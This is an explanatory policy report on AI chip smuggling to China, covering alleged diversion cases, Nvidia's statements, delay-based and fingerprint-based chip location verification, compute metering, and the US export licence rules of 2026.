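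If each server held eight GPUs, the servers in the filings would contain about 3,200, equal to 6% of the gap at Megaspeed. The filings do not show that these servers came from Megaspeed's stock. The Information estimated that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips worth over $7 billion, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal*. That is more than Megaspeed is known to have imported, and the chips the network "moved" did not necessarily all go to China.

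### What Nvidia now concedes

Huang used to deny that AI chips were being diverted. In May 2025, according to Fortune, he said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," adding that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. In November 2025 he again said that Nvidia had found no diversion.

By December 2026 he had changed his position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. He said he had first suspected diversion "around 2025". He said the chips were diverted "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", and he considered the supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to follow.

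He did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible, saying that Nvidia had found no proof of this but was still investigating. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was sending or would send them on to China. That assurance is narrow, because a seller that checks very little will rarely suspect its customers. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to The Business Times.

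It is also unclear who was in charge of those employees. House members said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he wasn't. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. Its Fleet Intelligence software is also meant to help. But Huang accepts in his statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asks for a partnership with the government. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, though a person familiar with them told NPR that the department does not view the company as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

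### Evidence from outside the sellers

Trade and procurement records provide a check that does not depend on Nvidia or its customers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

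The university purchases averaged about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, less than 0.1% of the number that Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents named, and a careful smuggler would not name them. The records are better evidence of routes than of quantities. They also show that some sellers didn't hide what they were shipping, so customs offices could have found these products by looking for them.

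On 12 November 2026, the American researcher Will Depue published a newer method, which looks for traces of the hardware in the AI models themselves. Fakti.bg describes how it works. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Before training, a computer sets their starting values with a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose numbers look random but are always the same from the same starting point. GPUs have different numbers of computing blocks, and the way a GPU spreads this job across its blocks affects which value goes where. Training changes the weights, but traces of the starting pattern can survive.

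Depue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and hardware, and compared them with published models. He reports that six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, match Blackwell GPUs. He exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights on a real B300, a Blackwell chip, but an H100 did not produce the same result.

He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. That is encouraging, but the error rate could still be as high as about 12%, because a method with that rate would get all 24 right about once in 20 attempts. The exact matches are stronger evidence, since 445 rows are very unlikely to agree by chance. Other researchers have not yet confirmed the results.

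Even if the method is reliable, it can't show where a chip was. A Chinese developer might have rented the Blackwell GPUs in Malaysia, which would not automatically have broken US rules. The method also identifies only the hardware that generated the starting values, and the developer could have trained the model on other machines. Depue estimates that the five main training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell GPUs in total. That is under a tenth of the chips in the allegations that Epoch AI collected, so evidence from these models could not confirm Epoch's total even if all of those GPUs had been smuggled.

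### What a better register would have caught

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. A register that handled a few very large buyers well would therefore have covered most of that computing power, even if it missed every small smuggler.

| What went wrong, or allegedly did | Would a register have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The Thai buyer had no room for 80,000 chips | Yes, if buyers had to name a data centre and someone checked its power supply |
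| Nvidia could not find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips | Yes, if owners had to report where each chip was, including chips still in boxes |
| Hardware reached Megaspeed after Nvidia's block | Yes, if every seller had to consult the register and it showed the block |
| Shipments openly listed restricted chips on their way to China | Yes, if customs offices compared their records with the register |
| An employee allegedly vouched for an inspection | Only if an independent inspector repeated it |
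| A front company hid its owners or purpose | Usually not |
| Dummy servers carried genuine labels | No, if inspectors only read the labels |

The first four failures all happened because nobody compared the relevant information that different parties held. Nvidia knew that it had found only 86,000 chips, and shipping records showed that 136,000 had arrived. A register with a deadline for reporting installation would have allowed the two numbers to be compared within months. It would also have had to track chips that were moved after installation. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for more than 50,000 H100s, and any chips there presumably had to be moved.

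A register would not have forced anyone to act on the information in it. BIS had suspicions about Megaspeed in 2024, and hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars was still arriving in early 2026. A register would also have had little effect on small front companies. In one case, prosecutors said two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, and sent 400 A100 GPUs to China.

The dummy servers would have passed any check that only compared labels with the register. Catching the switch would have required an inspector to test whether the machines worked, or a chip that could prove its own identity.

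## Can chips report where they are and how they are used?

Requiring each chip to sign a message with its own key would have exposed the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Timing the reply also helps locate the chip, because a reply that arrives quickly can't have come from far away. This is called ping-based or delay-based location verification, after the short messages ("pings") that engineers send to test a network connection.

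### How timing limits distance

The check needs a trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, and a chip that can perform attestation. It has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the expected chip.
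4. Software converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal travels there and back, so the limit is

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

where *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the time between the challenge and the reply. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 ms, then

*d* ≤ 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km,

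and the chip is somewhere within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

The chip is probably much closer than the calculated limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment takes time to forward messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. For example, if a chip is 300 km away, the signal spends 3 ms travelling there and back. If everything else adds 4 ms, the total is 7 ms and the calculated limit is 700 km.

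An owner can easily delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The owner also can't prepare the reply in advance, because only the landmark knows the random number until it sends it. Adding delay therefore only widens the area in which the chip could be. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, can't reply to a landmark in Singapore in less than 38 ms. If a reply takes 60 ms, the chip might be in Shanghai or in Singapore with a bad connection, so the owner hasn't shown that it is nearby.

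Export controls don't require a precise position. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore in under 20 ms can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Hanoi would be harder to clear, because the Chinese border is only about 130 km away and a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 ms. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

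AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a case where the technique might have worked. Bloomberg had reported that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A chip in Moscow would have needed at least about 50 ms to reply to a landmark in Mumbai. If the chips had supported location verification, thousands of missing or slow replies would have given investigators a reason to visit the buyer.

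Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a smuggler with a private radio link could keep a chip farther away than a limit based on fibre speed implies. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, and a 10 ms round trip would then place the chip within 1,500 km.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also warns about dark fibre, spare cable that a company can use privately. Signals in it avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. They can't exceed the speed of light in glass, but they could make a chip seem closer than it is if a regulator estimated distances from typical internet delays.

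### Pings or inspections?

In 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET's newsletter:

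| Method | How it finds the chip | Did it meet all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts the chip to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A program lists the operator's chips | No |
| GPS | A receiver uses satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | Software infers a place from the networks the chip connects to | No |
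| Ping | A trusted server times the reply | Yes |

None of the rejected methods was secure enough. CNAS's 2023 scheme was based on one of them, mail-in inspection, so its cheap random checks may be less reliable than its sampling formula suggests.

When a chip reports its location, whether the owner can forge the report matters more than how precise it is. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, while timing is often accurate only to hundreds of kilometres. But a GPS receiver may not pick up satellites inside a data centre, and IAPS found that equipment costing about $200 could fake the signal.

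CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

The ranking held across all ten million simulations, under every combination of assumptions that the researchers tried, presumably including many pessimistic ones. Because the simulations rest on assumptions rather than observations, they don't show how many smuggled chips a real system would find. Feldgoise himself said that the system might deter some smuggling, but that nobody could know how much.

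Pings are cheaper than inspections because an inspector has to visit every additional data centre, while a landmark can check another thousand chips at almost no extra cost. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. If it lasted four years and covered the 1 million controlled chips that CNAS believed were abroad in 2023, it would cost at most 25 cents per chip per year. CNAS's register and inspection programme would cost $11 million a year for up to 30,000 inspections, or about $370 per inspection.

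These figures cover different work, since CNAS's total includes the cost of a register. Investigating a false alarm in Malaysia would cost the same whichever method raised it. Even so, the gap is large enough that a large cost overrun would not make pings the more expensive method per check.

A weekly ping can show that a chip is still within range of Singapore, while an inspector can open boxes, question staff and find out why a chip has stopped replying. Avellar recommends using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or arranging a video check when something looks wrong.

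### What Nvidia's software does

By December 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The article also says that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and that Nvidia denied having any.

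The resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia and to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it measures memory bandwidth, the condition of the links between GPUs, and memory errors that can warn of a failing chip, as well as power, temperature and utilisation. Nvidia published the code for the program that runs on each server so that customers could audit it. The program only collects data and cannot switch a GPU off.

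Nvidia moved in steps towards making use of the software compulsory. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that did not enrol. Enrolment was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

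The 30 November requirement went further and applied to some neoclouds anywhere outside the United States. Nvidia also said that Fleet Intelligence now covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, according to CBS News, a similar number to the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. An Nvidia spokesperson had said in October that tens of millions of its GPUs were in service in approved countries, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If that is right, the software probably covered less than 1% of them, although the spokesperson's figure may have included chips outside data centres.

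Coverage is also likely to be best among buyers who are least likely to smuggle chips. While the software was optional, a smuggler could decline to install it. The new requirement deals with this for honest neoclouds and for front companies that want to keep buying. But a front company that plans to disappear after one large order may never switch the servers on, and so never install the software. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence with the chips it had sold, including those sold through Super Micro and other server makers.

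Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who failed to comply.

The method of verifying locations may matter most. Attestation proves which chip is replying, but not where it is. If Nvidia uses its own landmarks to time the chip's signed replies, the location is hard to fake. An address that the operator enters when setting up the software is no more reliable than an entry in a sales register. Hopper chips can't perform attestation, and most of the servers traced to companies linked to Alice Huang contained them.

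### The dispute over feasibility

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported chips, and an industry association has called this "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, argued in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

Foster seems to be right about the basic technology. According to the 2024 IAPS paper, software alone would probably be enough, without new hardware. Nvidia then demonstrated a version that used the security features of its existing chips. No fundamental invention is needed, at least for Blackwell and later chips whose owners cooperate.

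The industry's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable across millions of chips and dozens of countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale". One reason it gave was that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, so interpreting the data would take a lot of infrastructure and international cooperation.

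This makes location data incomplete, but it can still be collected. It is possible to establish that a chip isn't in China without knowing who is renting it. Locating chips is also easier than the "real time" requirement suggests. Servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars rarely move, so a weekly check would catch most diversion soon enough to be useful.

It is still unclear how well the system works against determined cheats. Nvidia has not published an independent test of its location checks, and a demonstration with willing customers does not show whether the checks would catch smugglers. Nvidia could resolve much of this uncertainty with a trial in which it places a few hundred chips at sites unknown to the testers, lets some operators cheat, and publishes how many false locations the system accepted.

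Feasibility also depends on what happens when a chip fails a location check. The IAPS paper suggests that a regulator could disable or slow a chip whose location it could not verify, but a network fault could then shut down a hospital's computers. The Chip Security Act avoids this danger by stating that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, a point that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, emphasises in *The Chip Security Act*. Under the bill, a failed check would lead to questions for the owner, but the chip would not be disabled.

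### Silence and stolen keys

A chip can't reply if it is switched off, in a box or disconnected from the network. Avellar notes that delay checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Pings could not have accounted for the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia failed to find at Megaspeed, because neither a chip in a sealed crate in Malaysia nor one hidden in Shanghai would have replied.

The length of the silence helps to separate the two. Consider an invented register of 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have taken 300. In any given week, another 2,000 chips are silent for innocent reasons such as repairs. The smuggled chips then make up

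300 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 13%

of the silent ones. If only 200 of the innocent chips are still silent after three months, the proportion rises to 300 ÷ 500 = 60%. Waiting saves inspectors a lot of wasted visits, but it also gives a shell company three months to close.

A regulator could reduce this problem by asking owners to declare stored and broken chips in advance. It would then send inspectors to a sample of the declared storage sites and to any chip that stopped reporting without explanation.

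Stolen keys are more serious because they can produce a false reply rather than no reply. If someone extracts the key from a chip, an ordinary computer near the landmark can sign the challenges while the chip runs in another country. The regulator would see a fast, correctly signed reply and have no reason to investigate.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says that Nvidia did not design its chip security to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. These attacks need expensive equipment and skilled people, so a small reseller would struggle to carry them out on hundreds of chips, though a government or a very large company might manage it. The threat depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip. If each chip has its own key, stealing one key compromises only that chip, but a flaw that exposed keys through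 software could affect a whole generation of chips.

### Recognising a chip by its imperfections

Tee and Happel proposed identifying chips by tiny differences between them instead of by a stored key. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike. Some parts of one chip may be slightly faster than the same parts of another, even though both chips pass every test.

Their program reveals these differences by having different parts of the GPU try to add one to a shared counter at the same time. It records the order in which they succeed and repeats this many times. The resulting pattern, or fingerprint, is similar each time the same chip runs the program but differs from other chips' patterns.

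If a chip had a single fixed fingerprint, someone could record it, move the chip abroad and replay the recording. The program therefore takes a random number called a seed, which changes the race and the resulting pattern. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for many secret seeds. Later a landmark would send one of those seeds, compare the reply with the record, and never use that seed again.

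The researchers tested the program on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. From each set of ten runs, they used eight as the record and checked the other two against it. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match from two runs.

This result is promising, but the sample was very small. There are 276 pairs among 24 chips and about 500 billion among a million, so a real fleet is far more likely to contain two chips with fingerprints too similar to tell apart. The researchers also had not established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, warm up or are moved. They presented the paper at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference, and described it as a proof of concept.

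Timing may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, or 2,900 ms, which is far longer than the signal takes to cross Asia. To calculate a distance, the landmark would have to subtract the running time. If a smuggler found a way to run the program just 1% faster, the saving would be 29 ms. That would hide

200 × 29 ÷ 2 = 2,900 km

of extra distance. Overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, might be enough. A practical version would need to be much faster or have a running time that nobody could shorten.

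Recording the fingerprints would be less of a burden. At eight runs per seed, preparing one seed for each day of a year would take about 2.4 hours per chip. But the manufacturer has to record them before the sale, so the method offers little help with chips that smugglers already have.

### What chips could show about their use

A regulator cannot tell from a chip's location what the chip is computing. To oversee AI training, the regulator would want to know whether thousands of chips were working together on one model and roughly how much computation they had done.

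Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic between chips, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training a large model tends to keep power use high for weeks and involves heavy traffic between chips, which constantly exchange the results of their calculations.

Adding up the operations would give the size of a training run. For example, 10,000 H100s that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, would complete

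10<sup>4</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>

operations in a month of 2.6 million seconds. The EU's AI Act uses the same number as a threshold, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". A regulator could compare the counters' total with the developer's declaration.

The total number of operations would not be enough to identify a large training run. Running a popular chatbot for a month can take as many operations as training a model, and so can a large climate simulation. A developer might also split one training run between three cloud companies, so that no single company's figures crossed the threshold. To add up the parts, a regulator would need to know which chips had worked on the same job.

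Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones most relevant to measuring use came out as follows:

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected | Currently deployable |
| Power meters | Large, steady computing loads | Currently deployable for rough detection |
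| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable if operators cooperate |
| On-chip metering | How many operations each chip has done | Requires R&D |

"Requires R&D" means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The H100 can already count operations, but the counts are hard to trust. Engineers designed the existing counters for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest design against someone determined to cheat. They may be adequate for a cloud company that has no reason to lie, such as one reporting on its customers.

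Stronger designs would build the meter into the hardware. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is fewer than 400 million in total, under 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Each block would count down an allowance and require a new licence when it ran out. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip. This second design would be easier to protect, but nobody has shown how much it would slow the chip down.

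Researchers cited by Ansari expect development to take between 18 months and four years, and widespread adoption another four years. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore reach broad coverage between about 2032 and 2034. Even this timeline assumes that leading chip designers take part.

Workload classifiers are available sooner because they use data that cloud companies already have. In the research that Ansari reviews, classifiers recognised AI training across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Most of their alerts could still be false alarms if training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, and a classifier were right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct. Nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when customers try to disguise their jobs.

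Power meters are even less specific. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which a large office building can also use. Today's largest training clusters draw many megawatts and would be easier to find, but meters still couldn't distinguish AI from other heavy computing.

### What telemetry could expose

Usage data is commercially sensitive even if it doesn't contain an AI model or the model's data. A cloud company's utilisation figures show how much of its hardware is idle, which would interest its lenders and competitors. A sudden rise in activity across thousands of GPUs could reveal that an AI developer has begun training a new model.

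In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava showed how easily such data can leak. It found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations by looking at monitoring pages on the open internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Anyone could see exact GPU models and unique device identifiers on the pages without a password. The pages also showed that nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle, although Lava cautioned that this snapshot did not represent the whole industry.

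The data came from DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool that operators run themselves, so the leak was not a breach of Fleet Intelligence. The operators had left their monitoring pages open to anyone. A better-designed central service could prevent that mistake, but it would also hold many companies' data, so a single breach could expose far more than one careless operator does.

Monitoring software can have security flaws. Lava described one in DCGM Exporter that let an outsider crash the monitoring without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 8.2 out of 10 and says an attack might also disclose information. Nvidia has fixed the flaw. Publishing the code of Fleet Intelligence's server program makes it easier for outsiders to find such flaws, but customers still have to install the updates.

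Lava's research also turned up possible evidence of smuggling. It found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 Blackwell GPUs. Of the Blackwell GPUs, 32 were B300s, which Nvidia can't ship to China without a US licence. Tom's Hardware reported that the B300s were inside China Telecom's network, but Lava warned that an address in China might only be relaying traffic to hardware elsewhere and that its findings did not prove an export violation.

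CSET rejected internet addresses, among other network clues, as insecure, and Lava's warning illustrates why. A timed challenge could have helped. If the B300s had sent signed replies to a landmark in Shanghai within 5 ms, they would almost certainly have been within 500 km of the city, whichever address they used.

The location check would need only the chip's identity, its signed reply and the time the reply took. A regulator enforcing export controls could collect these and leave utilisation, memory traffic and power readings with the operator. Fleet Intelligence currently combines location with detailed operating data because Nvidia built it to help customers manage their machines. Nvidia could offer an audit version that sends BIS much less data, and neoclouds worried about their customers' privacy would have good reason to ask for it.

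## What do US licences and laws require of suppliers?

Nvidia can change what Fleet Intelligence collects, or stop requiring it, at any time, but a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence, or breaks the licence's terms, is breaking the law. Licences are still the main way the US government imposes duties on chip suppliers. In 2026 BIS made licences easier to get for some sales to China and began requiring them for many more sales elsewhere.

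### An application to sell H200s to China

The exporter, not the buyer, applies for the licence online with BIS. It describes the product, quantity, price and intended use, and names the buyer, the final recipient and anyone else who will handle the goods on the way. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, then approves or refuses the application. An approval can come with conditions, such as a limit on quantity, a ban on resale, regular reports or site visits.

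BIS applies a presumption of denial to most advanced AI chips going to China, meaning it will normally refuse a licence. On 15 January 2026 it switched to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, on terms it published in the Federal Register (2026).

The rule defines these chips partly by their total processing performance (TPP). To calculate TPP, multiply the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

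1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The rule also limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor. The manufacturers' specifications give roughly these figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
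| *Limit in the rule* | *below 21,000* | *below 6,500* | |

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

Suppose that Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The process would go like this:

1. **Nvidia shows that American customers won't go short.** It certifies that the sale will not delay any US order or take foundry capacity away from chips for US users. It also states how many H200s it has shipped in the United States. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers, so if Americans have received 400,000, all the Chinese buyers together can have 200,000.
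2. **It describes the buyer's security.** The application has to list the cloud company's physical security measures and its checks on its own customers. It must also name any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.
3. **BIS and the other agencies decide.** Meeting all the conditions gets an application considered, but does not guarantee a licence.
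4. **A laboratory tests the chips.** The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale. It can pick a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia claimed.
5. **Nvidia ships the chips and keeps its records.** BIS's general rule is that exporters keep records for five years. The period starts again if the exporter learns that someone has moved the chips on or diverted them.

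The laboratory's test is the best check in this procedure because an independent tester examines the actual chips. But it shows only what the chips are. To learn where they go afterwards, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells Nvidia. A Chinese cloud company has little reason to admit that it will rent chips to a military contractor, and Nvidia has few ways to find out.

The Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, but anyone applying to export H200s to China already has to report the number of US shipments. That figure would also help a regulator reconcile a register of exported chips.

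The 50% limit may also become tighter in practice. It compares shipments of the same product, so China's allowance would stop growing once American customers moved to newer chips.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. Collecting that share raised legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 Trump instead put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for those that stay in the United States for uses such as data centres. TSMC packages its chips in Taiwan, so an H200 has to enter the United States for its laboratory test before it can go to China. Nvidia owes the duty when the chip arrives, which comes to $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000.

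Few chips now take this route. According to Eastland, Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence. China has also placed its own limits on buying them.

The rule also, oddly, treats a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia more strictly than one in Shanghai. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to the Shanghai site case by case, but still presumes that it will refuse those for Malaysia, where American officials could inspect the chips more easily. Even if BIS wanted every chip to pass through a US laboratory first, that would not explain the difference, since chips for Malaysia could do so too.

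### The sales that needed no licence

The buyers in the two largest alleged smuggling cases didn't have to go through anything like this. OBON was in Thailand, and Megaspeed operated in Singapore and Malaysia. Until 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips could generally go to all three countries without a licence.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed this gap by requiring licences worldwide. BIS published it in January 2025, and companies were due to comply from 15 May. It sorted countries into tiers, with the easiest terms for 18 close partners and fixed allocations of computing power for many others. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models. When the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, it did not say what would replace it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

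The older rules stayed in force. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), they required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS issued further guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in May 2026. But the ownership rule depends on the seller knowing who owns the buyer. A seller that believed a buyer in Singapore was independent would not apply for a licence, and BIS would have no application to examine.

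The November rule requires a licence for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Holland & Knight add that sales to the United Arab Emirates need one unless everyone involved has advance approval. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. That power matters because a smuggler can set up the next front company in a country not yet on the list.

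Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports each sale to BIS by the start of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports are the closest US law has come to a sales register, but they need not include serial numbers. If Amazon bought 500 GPUs for a data centre in Johor, an inspector could use the report to check how many were there, but not to confirm that they were the ones Amazon had bought.

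The exemption also means the most regular reports will cover American companies, which are probably the least likely to smuggle. For other buyers, BIS gets its information from licence applications, which describe what the parties plan to do.

### When renting out chips needs a licence

US export controls apply to exports, which send an item out of the United States; re-exports, which move it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its use or user within a foreign country. When a developer in Beijing rents GPUs in Johor, it sends data over the internet and gets results back. The chips do not move, and the cloud company still owns and runs them, so a rule about shipments does not cover the rental.

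BIS wanted to stop companies from getting around its restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as BIS (2026) put it in announcing the November rule. The rule does this by attaching conditions to the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that two things are true:

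- the data centre gives, or will give, computing power to companies from a restricted country, meaning that their headquarters or ultimate parent is there
- the chips providing that computing power have a combined TPP of more than 12 million.

The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). About 760 H100s or H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach the threshold. Five racks of 72 Blackwell chips would also be enough.

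BIS also regards a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. A cloud company can therefore need a licence for chips that have been in its building for years, even if somebody else imported them. Some examples may help:

| Situation | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers buys 500 H100s | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
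| Amazon buys 500 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia | No, but the supplier has to report the sale |
| A Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s and tells the seller that it will rent 900 to a Chinese developer | Yes, because 900 H100s exceed the threshold |
| The same data centre plans to rent out only 500 to Chinese companies | No |
| It later raises the 500 to 900 | Yes, and the data centre has to get the licence |
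| It rents 900 to a Chinese retailer only for recommending products to shoppers | No, but BIS must receive a report |

Amazon's exemption covers only the licence for Malaysia. WilmerHale point out that American cloud companies are not exempt from the rule on renting, so Amazon would still need a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold allows.

The threshold is low for training. At the speed assumed earlier, about 40% of peak, 750 H100s would take roughly 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated shipments of more than twice that much computing power as small orders that didn't need a licence.

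The rule adds up chips across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". If a Chinese developer rented 700 chips from each of ten cloud companies, training one large model across all ten sites would probably link them, because the chips would have to keep exchanging results. Running a finished model separately at each site might not, since each copy can answer users on its own. The rule is therefore better suited to limiting training than to limiting the use of trained models.

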